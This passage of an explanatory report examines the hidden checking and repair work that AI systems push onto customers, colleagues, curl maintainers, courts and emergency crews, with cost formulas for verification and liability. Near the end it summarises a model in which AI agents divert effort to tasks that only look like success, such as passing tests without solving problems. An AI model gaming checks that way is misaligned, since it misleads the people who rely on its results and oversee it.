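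Even that may be optimistic. One request in 20 contains a planted error, and if real errors are rarer, people will have less reason to stay alert between tests. Someone who fears a bad score may refuse anything doubtful, which catches more errors but also blocks more correct changes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff. The company would learn more if it promised to use the results only to improve the prompts, training and workload.

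### Prompts and displays that help

Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans when asked to approve them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users see a plan before the work starts and can compare it with what they wanted. The 39% rate suggests that many users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch 39% of bad ones, since some may have changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing the plan.

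Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people and agents working together did better than agents alone. In their own second study, some participants used the list of assumptions to find errors. This makes sense because users can judge an assumption such as "the family lives outside the state" at once, without reading the log. Similarly, supermarket shoppers usually correct a missed scan when the machine prompts them, perhaps because the prompt concerns one item they have just handled.

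The travel company could apply this to Anna's prompt by naming both travellers and showing a £40 charge beside each. It could also ask her who will be flying on Monday before it shows her the agent's summary. Mitchell and colleagues call this a pre-commitment mechanism, because she gives her own answer before the agent's can influence it. If she ticks only her own name, ordinary software can compare that with the passenger list and stop the change without anyone having to notice the extra traveller.

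Every added question takes the customer's time, and there is early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. The company could therefore show the question only for bookings with more than one traveller. To find out whether the question works, the company could show it to a random half of the people in its next test and compare how many extra-traveller errors get through in each half.

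## Counting the work that reaches colleagues and bystanders

Planted errors measure how many of an agent's mistakes its users catch. The mistakes users miss reach someone else, perhaps a colleague who has to redo the work, or a stranger like Ben who finds out at the airport. The deployer seldom has a record of the time these people spend.

### Correcting colleagues' work

Most of the evidence on colleagues comes from surveys. The best known is about "workslop", AI-made work that looks competent but has too little substance to be useful. Stanford University researchers and a workplace consulting firm surveyed 1,150 workers, according to 404 Media. Fortune (2025) reports that 40% had come across workslop in the past month and that each piece took just under two hours to deal with. Just under half of the workslop passed between colleagues of the same rank.

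Fortune also puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies just to employees who received workslop. A manager who multiplied it by all 10,000 employees would get about $22 million a year, overstating the cost by a factor of about two and a half.

The two hours are the respondents' own estimate, which may be too high because people probably remember a report that took an afternoon to fix better than one that took five minutes. There is also no baseline. Colleagues sent each other poor work before they had AI, and fixing it would have taken some of those two hours anyway.

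A larger survey by the website Founder Reports questioned 2,078 employed US adults in April 2026. According to a press release carried by the radio station Q92.3, 45% had fixed or redone a coworker's work that they believed relied too heavily on AI, but only 7% did so regularly. Among people who use AI daily, the first figure was 59%, possibly because they work in teams that use more AI or are better at recognising it.

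Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 US business users of AI. Respondents spent four and a half hours a week correcting AI output, according to ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’*, though 92% said AI made them more productive. Both can be true, since someone who saves six hours with AI and spends four and a half correcting the result is still ahead. But the survey figure doesn't separate people's own AI output from their colleagues'. If a colleague does the correcting, the person who used AI keeps all six hours and the colleague loses four and a half.

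Colleagues often don't know that the work they are checking was produced with AI. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55% had passed off its output as their own. A colleague who thinks a person wrote a report may check the argument but not whether the sources exist.

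None of these surveys logged anyone's time. A software company could fairly easily log the time spent checking AI-written code, because many teams already require a second programmer to review each change. Suppose a programmer reviews ten changes a week at 30 minutes each. If her colleagues start using agents and send her 20 changes a week that take 40 minutes each, her reviewing time goes from five hours a week to more than 13. The company's figures would show twice as many changes but not the extra eight hours or more she spends each week reviewing them.

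To measure review time, the reviewers would have to log their minutes on a random sample of changes and note which ones an agent wrote. Timestamps in the team's software aren't enough, because the gap between submission and approval includes lunch and other work. The reviewers should also record how many changes needed fixing later, because an overwhelmed reviewer may just read faster.

### Security reports at curl

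One of the fullest records of work that reaches people outside the organisation comes from curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and has perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time, but most of the security team don't. Anyone can report a security flaw to them. From 2019 the project paid for genuine reports, and by July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them.

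By then curl was receiving about two reports a week. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop", and only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people each spent 30 minutes to three hours on a report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. With one genuine flaw in every 20 reports, the team spent at least 30 hours on reports for each flaw it found. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could use up all of that time.

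These are one maintainer's estimates, but they are more specific than most. In his weekly email of 20 December 2025, Stenberg counted twelve submissions in a week through the reporting platform HackerOne, none of them confirmed, and felt he had done nothing else. The project had asked submitters to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banning them didn't help much either, because they could open a new account the next day. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

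Within weeks the reports got much better and more frequent. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the share of reports that were confirmed at 15% to 16%, about the same as in 2024, with almost every report now using AI. Ending the payments may have discouraged people who were guessing, but better AI tools probably explain much of the change, because maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and many other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend.

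By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). On one public holiday, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours (Stenberg's weekly email, 18 May 2026), as many as curl would have received in two months two years earlier.

Better reports didn't reduce the work. In a typical week, about one of the seven reports was now a genuine vulnerability. Stenberg's later figures suggest that another three were ordinary bugs. The remaining three were neither, and those alone exceed curl's weekly total in early 2025. Genuine vulnerabilities also take longer to handle. Once the team has verified one, somebody has to write the fix, work out which versions are affected and publish an explanation. Much of the work had therefore moved from verification to repair. Stenberg was spending nearly all his days on it, and his wife told him for the first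 time that she was worried about his hours.

The maintainers took July 2026 off from handling vulnerability reports. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because it gave them time to review other people's proposed changes and do the work they enjoyed. He knew of no harm to users but said it was too early to be sure. The reports then resumed. Since 26 October, the maintainers have asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess them. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, so the overload now puts curl's users at slightly more risk.

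### Invented citations in court

Courts have better records of time spent, because lawyers bill by the hour. In 2023 a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Most concern people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

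The count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It held only 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The number has nearly tripled in a year, though some of the growth may come from closer checking. The database leaves out invented citations that nobody notices, and in *AI Hallucination Cases* Charlotin asks readers to send in cases he has missed.

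The most detailed record of time comes from a federal case in Alabama, where a lawyer filed several documents with fabricated citations and false statements of law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026) reproduces much of the judge's decision. The other side's lawyers and paralegals logged 218.9 hours on the problem, with a date and description for each task. The judge found the hours reasonable, partly because the court had spent "a similar amount of time" checking citations, drafting orders and reading the lawyer's explanations. He ordered the lawyer to pay the other side $55,597.

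Together that is almost 440 hours, or about eleven working weeks. The payment covered the opposing lawyers' half, but the public paid for the court's. This was an unusually bad case, because the lawyer never fully corrected his mistakes despite two court orders. Many of the hours were spent on the dispute about the citations rather than on looking them up.

Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, describes how American courts have decided who gets paid for this work:

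| Case | Who noticed the errors | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Williams v. Honl | Opposing lawyers | Just over $8,000 to the opponents |
| Support Community v. MPH | Opposing lawyers | Fees for dealing with the errors after they had filed their reply |
| Flycatcher v. Affable | A co-defendant's lawyers, who told the court when the author did nothing | Permission for them to seek fees |
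| Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty | Two of the defendants | No fees for a third defendant, whose lawyers joined in later and showed no hours |
| Noland v. Land of the Free | The court | $10,000 to the court, nothing to the opponents |

In the last case, 21 of the 23 quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, according to WisBlawg (2025), and the opposing lawyers hadn't noticed. They may have spent hours answering arguments based on cases that didn't exist, but the court refused to compensate them because they had missed the fabrications.

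Courts increasingly expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. In March 2026 a federal appeals court said that one side's failure to catch the other's false citations "gives us pause", but it didn't sanction that side, as EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) notes. Another court, quoted by ABA Journal, said that it should not be "the last line of defense" and that lawyers must do a basic check of the cases the other side cites.

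This spreads the cost to lawsuits in which nobody cited an invented case. Suppose a basic check takes an hour and one brief in 50 contains an invented case. Clients pay for 50 hours of checking to find that one case, and 49 of those hours never appear in a court decision or in Charlotin's database. Lawyers should probably have been doing some of this checking anyway, since people also misquoted cases before AI.

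### Driverless cars and emergency crews

If a taxi driver stops in a fire engine's way, a firefighter can wave him on, but if a driverless car does, the firefighter has to find out how to move it. San Francisco's fire department tracked 55 such incidents over six months in 2023, according to KALW (2023). Some cars drove through emergency tape or blocked fire station driveways, and police had to smash windows to disable others. When state regulators were about to vote on letting Cruise and Waymo charge for rides all over the city at any hour, the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told them it was "not our job to babysit their vehicles". Mission Local (2023) published the department's reports.

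A more serious incident happened in Austin, Texas, in 2026, when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer moved the car, and the ambulance service said that this was quick and did not significantly affect patient care (Axios, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). City officials later said that as many as five Waymo cars had blocked emergency crews that night, according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database. Waymo declined to attend a public safety meeting the city called about the incident (OECD, *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns*, 2026).

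Austin has documented 230 issues with self-driving cars, but The Texas Tribune (2026) also reports that accidents are rare. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, emergency crews may save more time on crashes than they lose on stopped cars. A count of blocked roads leaves out any such saving, as well as the time crews spend preparing. Police and firefighters in San Antonio have received training and guides on what to do with an unresponsive car, and that takes time even for crews who never encounter one.

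The number of incidents also doesn't measure how much time each one took. Even the minutes lost would be a poor measure of the harm, since a two-minute delay to an ambulance crew costs very little in wages but may matter a great deal to the patient.

Taxi drivers also notice when a passenger is asleep or ill, and can ask if they are all right. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on his way home in Los Angeles and woke to find firefighters opening the door to check on him.

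Governments have begun to respond. Texas will require robotaxi operators to have licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). In July 2026 the US road safety regulator said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from the manufacturers (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). The same month, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors called for fines on companies whose vehicles impede emergency response (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026).

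### Robodebt

The largest example, Australia's Robodebt scheme, did not involve AI agents. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used it to recover welfare payments it thought people shouldn't have received. The scheme relied on a calculation that a clerk could have done by hand. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

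This goes wrong for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so the calculation assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She therefore seems to have hidden A$13,000 from the welfare agency.

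Before the scheme, staff would usually have investigated a mismatch like this themselves, for instance by asking her employer for pay records, which the department had legal powers to demand. Under Robodebt, she had to disprove the debt. That could mean finding payslips from several years earlier, which she might not be able to get, for example if the company had since closed.

The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can summon witnesses, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that officials had continued it despite warnings about its legality. The commission also heard from families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

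Those sums don't include the hours people spent looking for payslips and waiting on the phone. The department recorded the money it recovered and the staff time it saved, so the scheme could look like a success in its figures even though recipients were doing that work.

### Cheap to produce, slow to check

An invented legal citation, a mistaken bug report and a Robodebt notice all take very little work to produce, and look much like valid ones until someone examines them. Before AI, writing a detailed report of a flaw in curl usually required understanding some of the code. That effort put off many people who had nothing to report, so a long, technical report was some evidence that its author knew the subject. Now that AI can write such reports, their length and technical detail are hardly evidence of that.

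Senders also gain from sending more reports. Curl paid an average of about $1,100 for each genuine report. If a reporter had the average 5% chance of sending a genuine one, each report was worth about $55 to them, which is plenty for a few minutes with a chatbot. Someone who knew nothing about the code would have had a lower chance, but could make up for it by sending more. Reporters didn't have to pay the team for the hours it spent reading.

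This can happen without greed. Stenberg thought many of the people sending bad reports believed they were helping, and the number of reports kept increasing after the money stopped. Driverless cars are somewhat different because nobody gains from blocking an ambulance, but the company saves a driver's wages on every trip while the fire department deals with the few that go wrong.

One remedy is to ask the sender to do more of the work. Stenberg asks reporters to begin with a short explanation written by a human, and to include a suggested fix and a "reproducer", a small program that triggers the flaw. The maintainer can then check the report more quickly by running the reproducer to see whether anything goes wrong. AI has made reproducers much easier to write too, so they no longer show that a reporter put in much effort, but they are still good evidence of a flaw in the code.

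### AI-found flaws that maintainers wanted

Some of this work is worthwhile. In the month Stenberg spent a week on twelve useless submissions, all three vulnerabilities that curl was preparing to announce had been found with AI-powered tools, according to his weekly email of 13 December 2025. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. By late 2026 he was objecting to the word "slop" because the false reports had almost stopped.

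In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's new code scanner, reported one of the worst flaws found in curl in a long time. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could have run its own program on the computer of someone uploading a file. The curl team confirmed the report within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg called the report "awesome" and recommended reading it.

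A few weeks later the same scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The project had asked for the scan. After several days of work, the maintainers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw | 1 |

These reports found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but a real vulnerability in only 11%. Curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so an earlier batch might have had a higher vulnerability rate. No user had ever run into most of the problems. Stenberg said the project might reconsider taking part if future findings were just as trivial.

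AI can also help the people doing the checking. Stenberg says AI reviewers often find another problem or two in a complicated change to curl after the human reviewers have finished, and are right more often than not. Free Law Project has a free tool that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million real ones and flags any it can't find. This makes invented cases quick to catch, but Hicks points out that somebody still has to read a real case to see whether it supports the argument.

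The obvious next step is an AI tool that sorts incoming reports before a person sees them. Suppose that 30 of 200 reports are genuine, and that the tool removes 60% of the other 170 but also discards 10% of the genuine ones. The maintainers would read 95 reports instead of 200 but miss three real flaws. Whether the time saved justifies that depends on how serious the three flaws are. Curl's 45 reports suggest that seriousness is hard for AI to judge, because the scanner rated all of them as vulnerabilities and the maintainers agreed about only five. A tool that just grouped duplicates and ran the reproducers would save less time but would be less likely to discard an important report.

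### Counting work that leaves no record

The travel company's agent will message hotels and change fellow travellers' seats, and other people will have to sort out some of its mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving these people a way to complain without an account. If the company does this, it can also use the complaint form to ask how long the problem took to deal with.

Complaints give only a minimum count of problems, because most people with a small problem won't report it. If the company gets 20 complaints a month, it can't tell whether there were 25 problems or 2,000. An increase in complaints is also hard to interpret, since the agent may have gotten worse or the form may have become easier to find.

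A second, independent list makes it possible to estimate how many incidents both lists missed. Suppose a driverless car company has received 40 complaints about blocked emergency crews, the fire department has logged 55 incidents, and 11 appear on both lists. The complaints therefore cover 11 of the department's 55 incidents, or one in five. If they also cover one in five of all incidents, there were about 200 in total, and 116 are on neither list. This method, which biologists use to count fish, assumes that the two lists are independent. But a serious incident is more likely to get onto both, so the true number is probably higher than 200.

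Public registers are less suitable for counting this work. The AI Incident Database groups similar cases under the first one reported, so a single entry can stand for many. Charlotin's database contains court decisions, so a lawyer who quietly withdraws a bad brief may never appear in it. Registers are more useful for finding out what kinds of problem to ask about.

The company can also survey a random sample of the people its agent contacts. Suppose the agent sends hotels 4,000 messages a month. The company phones 200 of the recipients and 120 answer its questions. Thirty of those had to check or correct something, which took them 12 minutes on average. If the 120 are typical, a quarter of the messages cause extra work and the hotels spend about 200 hours a month on it. If none of the 80 who didn't answer had any trouble, the figure falls to 120 hours. If the busiest hotels are the ones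 that didn't answer, it could be well over 200.

The sample should include people who never asked for the message. The questions should be about one recent message instead of a typical month, because people can remember a particular phone call better than an average. The company should also ask about similar messages from its human clerks. If those took the hotels 150 hours a month to handle, the agent has added only 50. The survey also takes people's time, so the company should keep it short and offer to pay respondents.

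The best figures will usually come from institutions that log their own time, as the lawyers in Alabama did. A fire department, a court or a software project could add a few fields to the records it already keeps:

- the date, and the organisation or product responsible, if known
- what arrived or happened
- how many people dealt with it, and for how many minutes each
- how much of that time went on finding out what was wrong, and how much on putting it right
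- the result, including cases where nothing was wrong

The last field matters because checks that find nothing also take time. Logging every incident would add to the burden, so a busy team might log only one randomly chosen week each quarter. The people keeping the log may have a reason to round up if they want compensation or stricter rules, while a company that pays for the time has a reason to round down. The Alabama judge could tell that 218.9 hours was reasonable because his own staff had done the same work. A deployer could test a log similarly by timing its own staff as they deal with a few of the same messages.

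## Putting a price on the shifted work

After a company has measured how many mistakes its customers catch and how long other people spend on the rest, it still has to weigh that work against the wages it saves. The comparison is easier if the company puts a price on the work, even when some of the prices are rough estimates.

### The net gain from one case

When an agent takes over a job from a paid worker, the net gain per case is:

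H − A − k − e[d·r + (1 − d)·L]

The company saves the old labour cost, H, and pays A to run the agent. Somebody spends k on routine checking, whether or not anything is wrong. The agent gets a share e of the cases wrong. The checker catches a share d of those errors. Each error she catches costs r to repair, and each one she misses causes a loss of L.

Here are some figures for the travel company whose agent changes flights. All of them are invented.

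| Term | Meaning | Figure | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Clerk's labour | €4 | Company, until the agent replaces the clerk |
| A | Running the agent | €0.50 | Company |
| k | Routine checking | €0.50 (two minutes) | Customer |
| e | Error rate | 2% | |
| d | Detection rate | 60% | |
| r | Repairing a caught error | €13.50 | Customer €7.50 (half an hour), company €6 |
| L | Loss from a missed error | €150 | Customer |

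Over 10,000 flight changes the agent makes 200 mistakes. Customers catch 120 of them and miss 80.

| | Company | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks' labour saved | +€40,000 | |
| Running the agent | −€5,000 | |
| Checking every change | | −€5,000 |
| Repairing 120 errors | −€720 | −€900 |
| Losses from 80 missed errors | | −€12,000 |
| Total | +€34,280 | −€17,900 |

The net gain is €16,380. The company's accounts would include only its own column, so the gain would appear about twice as large as it is. The customers' column includes people like Ben, who was travelling on a friend's booking.

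### Break-even error rates

If customers catch only 30% of the mistakes, they miss 140 and the net gain halves to €8,190. But the company saves €360 because it has 60 fewer repairs to help with. It therefore has a small financial reason to prefer that customers don't notice mistakes, unless those who lose money complain or leave.

With detection back at 60%, the net gain falls to zero when the agent gets about 4.4% of changes wrong (the €3 left after routine costs, divided by the average cost of an error, €68.10). With detection at 30%, it falls to zero at about 2.8%. The company itself would gain until the agent got 97% of changes wrong. Its customers would have left long before then, but an agent with a 6% error rate could do more harm than good for years while the company made money.

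Asking customers to check is worthwhile when e·d·(L − r) is greater than k, because checking costs k every time and saves L − r whenever it catches an error. With the same figures, checking saves €1.64 per change on average and costs €0.50. If nobody checked, the net gain would be only €5,000.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads figures from documents. A person should review a figure if its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error, plus the share of figures still wrong after review. If a review costs €1 and leaves 1% of figures wrong, it is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 6% for a mistake that would cost €20, and above 1.1% for one that would cost €1,000. A company that sends every case below one fixed confidence score to a person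 will therefore review too many cases where a mistake would cost little and too few where it would cost a lot.

For the travel company, routine checking costs more than it saves once the agent's error rate falls below about 0.6%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many cases a company must audit without finding an error to show that the rate is below a threshold, which is about three divided by that threshold. The travel company therefore needs about 490 clean audits in a row to be 95% confident that its agent's error rate is low enough.

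A better agent may also reduce the losses by less than the formula suggests, because the formula keeps k and d fixed while e changes. People who expect fewer mistakes may check less. In Lijo's model, a worker weighs each extra minute of checking against the errors it would catch. As the agent improves, this worker spends less time checking and lets through as many errors per 100 tasks as before, until the agent is good enough to need no checking. The exact result depends on simplifying assumptions, such as a constant chance of finding a mistake in each minute of checking. Still, a company shouldn't count on halving its customers' losses by halving the error rate.

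Checking also limits how much time even a perfect agent can save. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI study of AI on professional tasks, an expert needed 109 minutes on average to review a piece of work. According to Lijo, doing the work from scratch took 404 minutes. If an expert reviews everything, the job can get at most about 3.7 times faster, even if the model works instantly and never makes mistakes. OpenAI's announcement described models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, a figure that leaves out review time.

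### The clerk made mistakes too

So far the formula has assumed that clerks make no mistakes, which biases the comparison against the agent. If clerks had got 1% of changes wrong and nobody had caught those mistakes in time, customers would have lost €15,000 over 10,000 changes. Counting that €15,000 raises the agent's advantage to €31,380 and cuts the customers' loss from the switch to €2,900. The agent makes twice as many mistakes as the clerks did, but 80 get through instead of 100 because customers now catch some of them.

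That result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody caught the clerks' mistakes. If customers had caught 60% of them, at the same cost of repair, those mistakes would have cost only €6,810 and the agent's advantage would be €23,190. The company needs to audit a sample of the clerks' old bookings in the same way as the agent's, preferably with auditors who don't know which is which.

Leaving out errors can also make the AI look better than it is. Lijo reworks an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4, a model from 2023, handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They spent 30% less time on the task but gave about 25 more wrong answers per 100 tasks, so the AI saved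 time overall only if fixing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. Current models would do far better on that problem, but the same calculation works for any model.

Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost, which is useful when nobody can agree on L. Suppose clerks get 1% of changes wrong and nobody notices, while customers catch 30% of the agent's errors. The agent then leaves 140 missed mistakes, compared with the clerks' 100, and switching saves money as long as a missed mistake costs less than about €730. The company may not know whether the true cost is €150 or €300, but either would justify switching.

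The time customers save can also be counted as a benefit. If changing a flight took nine minutes by phone, including the wait, and takes four by chat, excluding the two minutes of checking already counted, each customer saves five minutes. Over 10,000 changes, that is worth €12,500 at €15 an hour. With the clerks' mistakes included, customers as a group would be €9,600 better off. They would break even if the chat saved each customer about 70 seconds. The company should measure how long changes take by phone and by chat, and include customers who give up on the chat and phone anyway.

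### Failed repairs and false alarms

Catching a mistake doesn't guarantee that somebody can fix it. Anna noticed the wrong change the same evening, but Sunday's flight might already have been full. If a fifth of the 120 repairs fail, customers lose another €3,600. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food assistance, sets separate rates for detecting an error and correcting it, both initially 80%. The travel company should measure the two rates separately, since a better summary won't help Anna if there are no seats left.

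Checkers also stop some correct changes. If customers refuse 2% of the agent's 9,800 correct changes, and each refusal costs €5 to sort out, the total is €980. That is small here, but it grows with the number of correct changes, so it can matter more as the agent improves. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) includes a similar term for honest customers whose payments a fraud system blocks.

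### What an unpaid hour is worth

The example prices a customer's hour at €15. *Time Is Money* found that survey respondents wanted, on average, just under €16 to give up an hour of leisure or unpaid work, but would pay only about €9.50 for an extra hour of leisure. The higher figure suits shifted work better because the company is taking time that customers already had, usually without asking.

At €9.50 an hour, the customers' loss in the first example falls from €17,900 to about €15,700, and at €30 it rises to €23,800. The choice of hourly rate has a limited effect here because most of the loss comes from missed errors, so the company would do better to focus on estimating those.

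Government agencies already price unpaid time when they write rules. HHS, the US health department, commissioned a framework for valuing the time that regulations take up, including tasks that employees sometimes do on their own time. EPA's *Handbook on Valuing Changes in Time Use Induced by Regulatory Requirements* (2020) does the same for environmental rules. *Regulatory Sludge*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, cites an official 2015 estimate that federal paperwork takes about 9.87 billion hours a year. A company could use these methods to put a figure on its customers' time.

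A common approach is to value leisure at a fraction of a person's wage, which puts a lower price on poor people's time. At one-third of the wage, two minutes are worth €1 for a lawyer who earns €90 an hour and 17 cents for a cleaner who earns €15. A company using those prices would conclude that the cleaner should do the extra checking. Asking people what they would pay has a similar flaw, since someone with little money can't offer much for an hour however badly she needs it. A single rate for everyone avoids this but still hides differences, such as when half an hour on the phone is a nuisance for someone at home but may take up a warehouse worker's break.

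### Why deployers check too little

In the first example, customers bear all €12,000 of the losses from missed errors. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built a model of what happens when many companies are in that position. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) Its main symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
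| w | The wage of the person who would otherwise do the task |
| cₐ | Cost of having an agent do it |
| cₕ | Cost of having a person verify the result |
| B | The most a deployer will pay for that verification |
| Lₐ | Amount of work that agents do |
| sᵥ | Share of that work which people can affordably verify |
| τ | How closely agents do what people intend, from 0 to 1 |
| Xₐ | Unverified work that goes against people's intentions |
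| ℓ | What the deployer pays for each unit of Xₐ |

A company uses an agent when the agent's cost, cₐ, is less than the wage, w, and has a person verify the work when the cost of verifying, cₕ, is less than B. The cost of verifying is w·t/S, where t is the time it takes for a mistake to appear and S is the checker's experience. Faulty code may fail within seconds, but a bad investment can take years to become apparent, and somebody has to bear the risk until then. An experienced checker is faster but paid more, so verification becomes more expensive if her pay rises faster than her speed.

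Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and companies may automate them anyway. The harmful part of that work is Xₐ = (1 − τ)(1 − sᵥ)Lₐ, where Lₐ is the amount of work agents do, sᵥ is the share of it that people verify, and τ is the share of the unverified work that is harmless. If agents do 10,000 units of work, people verify 70% of it, and τ is 0.9, then 3,000 units go unverified and 300 of those are harmful.

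The deployer chooses B to minimise the sum of its verification spending and ℓ·Xₐ, its bill for the harm. That bill can include court awards, insurance premiums and lost reputation. The deployer keeps raising B until another euro of verification saves it only one euro of liability. If ℓ is zero, the deployer pays nothing for the harm, so its cheapest choice is to verify as little as possible.

Suppose the travel company could pay a clerk €1 to check each change before it takes effect, and the clerk would catch every mistake that the customer had missed. Of those 80 mistakes, 60 are in the 2,000 bookings with several travellers and 20 are in the 8,000 bookings with one. Checking the group bookings would cost €2,000 and prevent €9,000 of losses, while checking the others would cost €8,000 and prevent €3,000.

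If the company had to pay for all its customers' losses, it would check only the group bookings. If it paid for 10% of the losses, checking those bookings would cost €2,000 and save it €900, so it would check nothing. It would start checking them once it bore more than about 22% of the losses. Making a company liable for part of the losses can therefore be enough to get it to check where it matters most, and it wouldn't check everything even if it were liable for all of them.

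Catalini and colleagues add that checking has benefits a company can't keep for itself. When one company works out how to check an agent's bookings, its rivals can copy the method. So even a company that pays for all the harm it causes may spend less on checking than would be best for everyone.

### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

The argument about liability requires only that checking costs the deployer money and prevents harm that falls partly on other people, so it depends little on the rest of the model. Catalini and colleagues sketch the argument and promise a full treatment later, but the travel example gives the same result without their equations.

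Their larger claims need more support. They argue that human capacity to verify will limit how much value an economy gets from AI, but their model assumes that agents' work adds nothing to output unless people can verify it. For the travel company, that would make a correct flight change worthless if nobody could afford to check it. Verification would limit output less if the model counted unverified work at what it is usually worth.

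They also argue that the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify will keep widening. This follows if computing power keeps growing while checking still depends on experienced people, who become scarcer as agents take over the junior jobs in which people learn. They take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given in the core model. They acknowledge that better checking tools would narrow the gap.

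AI might do the checking instead. Catalini and colleagues expect this to create false confidence, because an AI checker tends to share the blind spots of the AI it checks, but they assume the size of that effect and don't measure it. However, Anthropic's automatic reviewer caught far more planted errors than people did. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer corrected the mistake every time it looked up a figure that exposed one, but failed when it didn't look. When told that 3% of drafts contained an error, though the true rate was 30%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Both tests used planted errors, and the mistakes that two models share are more likely to be ones they make unprompted.

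Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) shows that more checking doesn't always leave people better off. In its model, AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work to tasks that only look like success, such as passing a test without solving the problem. If every company pays for more verification, agents do more useful work and companies want more staff. Wages then rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and gives agents that care partly about profit more reason to divert capacity again, undoing some of the benefit. Moving money from AI capacity to verification can still help if companies do it together.

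That effect depends on a fixed supply of workers and on agents that value their owner's profit. A single travel company is also too small to affect wages, so it can ignore the effect when deciding whether to check group bookings. A government that wanted every company to check more would have to give it more weight.

### What money measures badly

The formula has no term for stress. A supermarket attendant earns the same on a day when a customer screams at her as on a quiet one, so her wage doesn't measure the harm the abuse does. The GW Regulatory Studies Center lists frustration and humiliation among the burdens of paperwork, and notes that they lead some people to give up on benefits they are entitled to. The formula leaves out these people's distress and also understates their burden because they spend fewer hours on the form when they give up early.

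False accusations barely affect the total in a calculation like this. Suppose the travel company's agent also looks for stolen cards and blocks ten honest customers in every 10,000. Sorting out each case costs €13.50, so the ten cost €135, less than 1% of the net gain. The Ford electrician who lost his job over a cookie he had paid for would count as one false alarm.

It is more honest to report the accusations of theft and the abusive incidents separately, as counts per 10,000 cases, than to invent a price for them, because an invented price in a formula can look as solid as a wage. The company can then ask how large the unpriced harm would have to be to change its decision. In the first example, the answer is €16,380, or about €205 for each missed error. Many people would put the harm higher than that if the errors left children stranded or made people miss funerals.

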